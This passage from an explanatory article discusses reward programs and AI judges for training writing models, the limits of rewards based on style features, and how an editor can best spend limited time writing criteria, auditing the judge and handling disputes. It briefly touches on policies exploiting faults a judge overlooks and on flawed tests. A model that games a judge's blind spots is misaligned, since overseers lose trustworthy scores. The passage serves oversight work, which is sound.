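The multiplier was mild because, with 12 features in the average, a completely wrong feature could reduce the reward by at most a twelfth. This may be why dashes remained rare. Vocabulary variety moved slightly further from the human value. But overshooting would not have raised the policy's reward, because the program rewarded closeness to a human text. Oh and colleagues' editing model did overshoot when it tried to remove every fault.

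The study was small and didn't report whether readers preferred the combined version. The program also needed the author's own continuation as a reference. A new article on tidal power has no original to compare against, so a developer would have to use typical values from good articles of the same kind. That would reward a typical style, which may be a poor target for an unusually good writer.

### Where to spend human judgement

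An editor who has 50 hours for a project and spends ten minutes on each draft can read 300 drafts, or 0.3% of the 100,000 that a training run might produce. Her time is better used if each decision affects many drafts.

She does this most directly by writing the criteria, because she can decide which faults should bring the reward to zero and which can be offset by strengths elsewhere. Specific instructions seem to be worth the extra time, although the clearest evidence comes from a different task. Li and colleagues asked a language model for sound but difficult tests of whether an AI system can tell if a reply to a reviewer answers the criticism. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on a test the language model designed without human help, 83.1 on one designed with a one-sentence instruction from a person, and 65.9 on one designed with a detailed specification and selected sources.

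In a second subject, the detailed specification lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4, and the unaided result came from a single run. Still, the comparison suggests that an editor who just asks for "good, useful writing" leaves much of what she knows unused. In the medical experiments described earlier, a language model given a good reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own, so she might do better to choose or write a few good example articles than to write every criterion herself.

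She should set aside time to audit the judge. If 10% of high-scoring drafts have a fault that the judge overlooks, a random sample of 30 of them has a 96% chance of including at least one faulty draft. She should read the sample without seeing the scores, and repeat the audit as training continues, because the policy's style changes. She should also read some drafts that the gates rejected. OpenAI similarly found the flawed software tests by examining the problems that models kept failing.

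Settling disputed cases is a less efficient use of the editor's time. If two judges disagree strongly about 5% of 100,000 drafts, settling every dispute would take more than 800 hours. Developers can instead leave those drafts out of training, which improved results in one of the experiments described earlier. Many disputes may be close calls on which another editor would disagree with her. Reading a few is still worthwhile, because some will come from an ambiguous criterion that she can rewrite.
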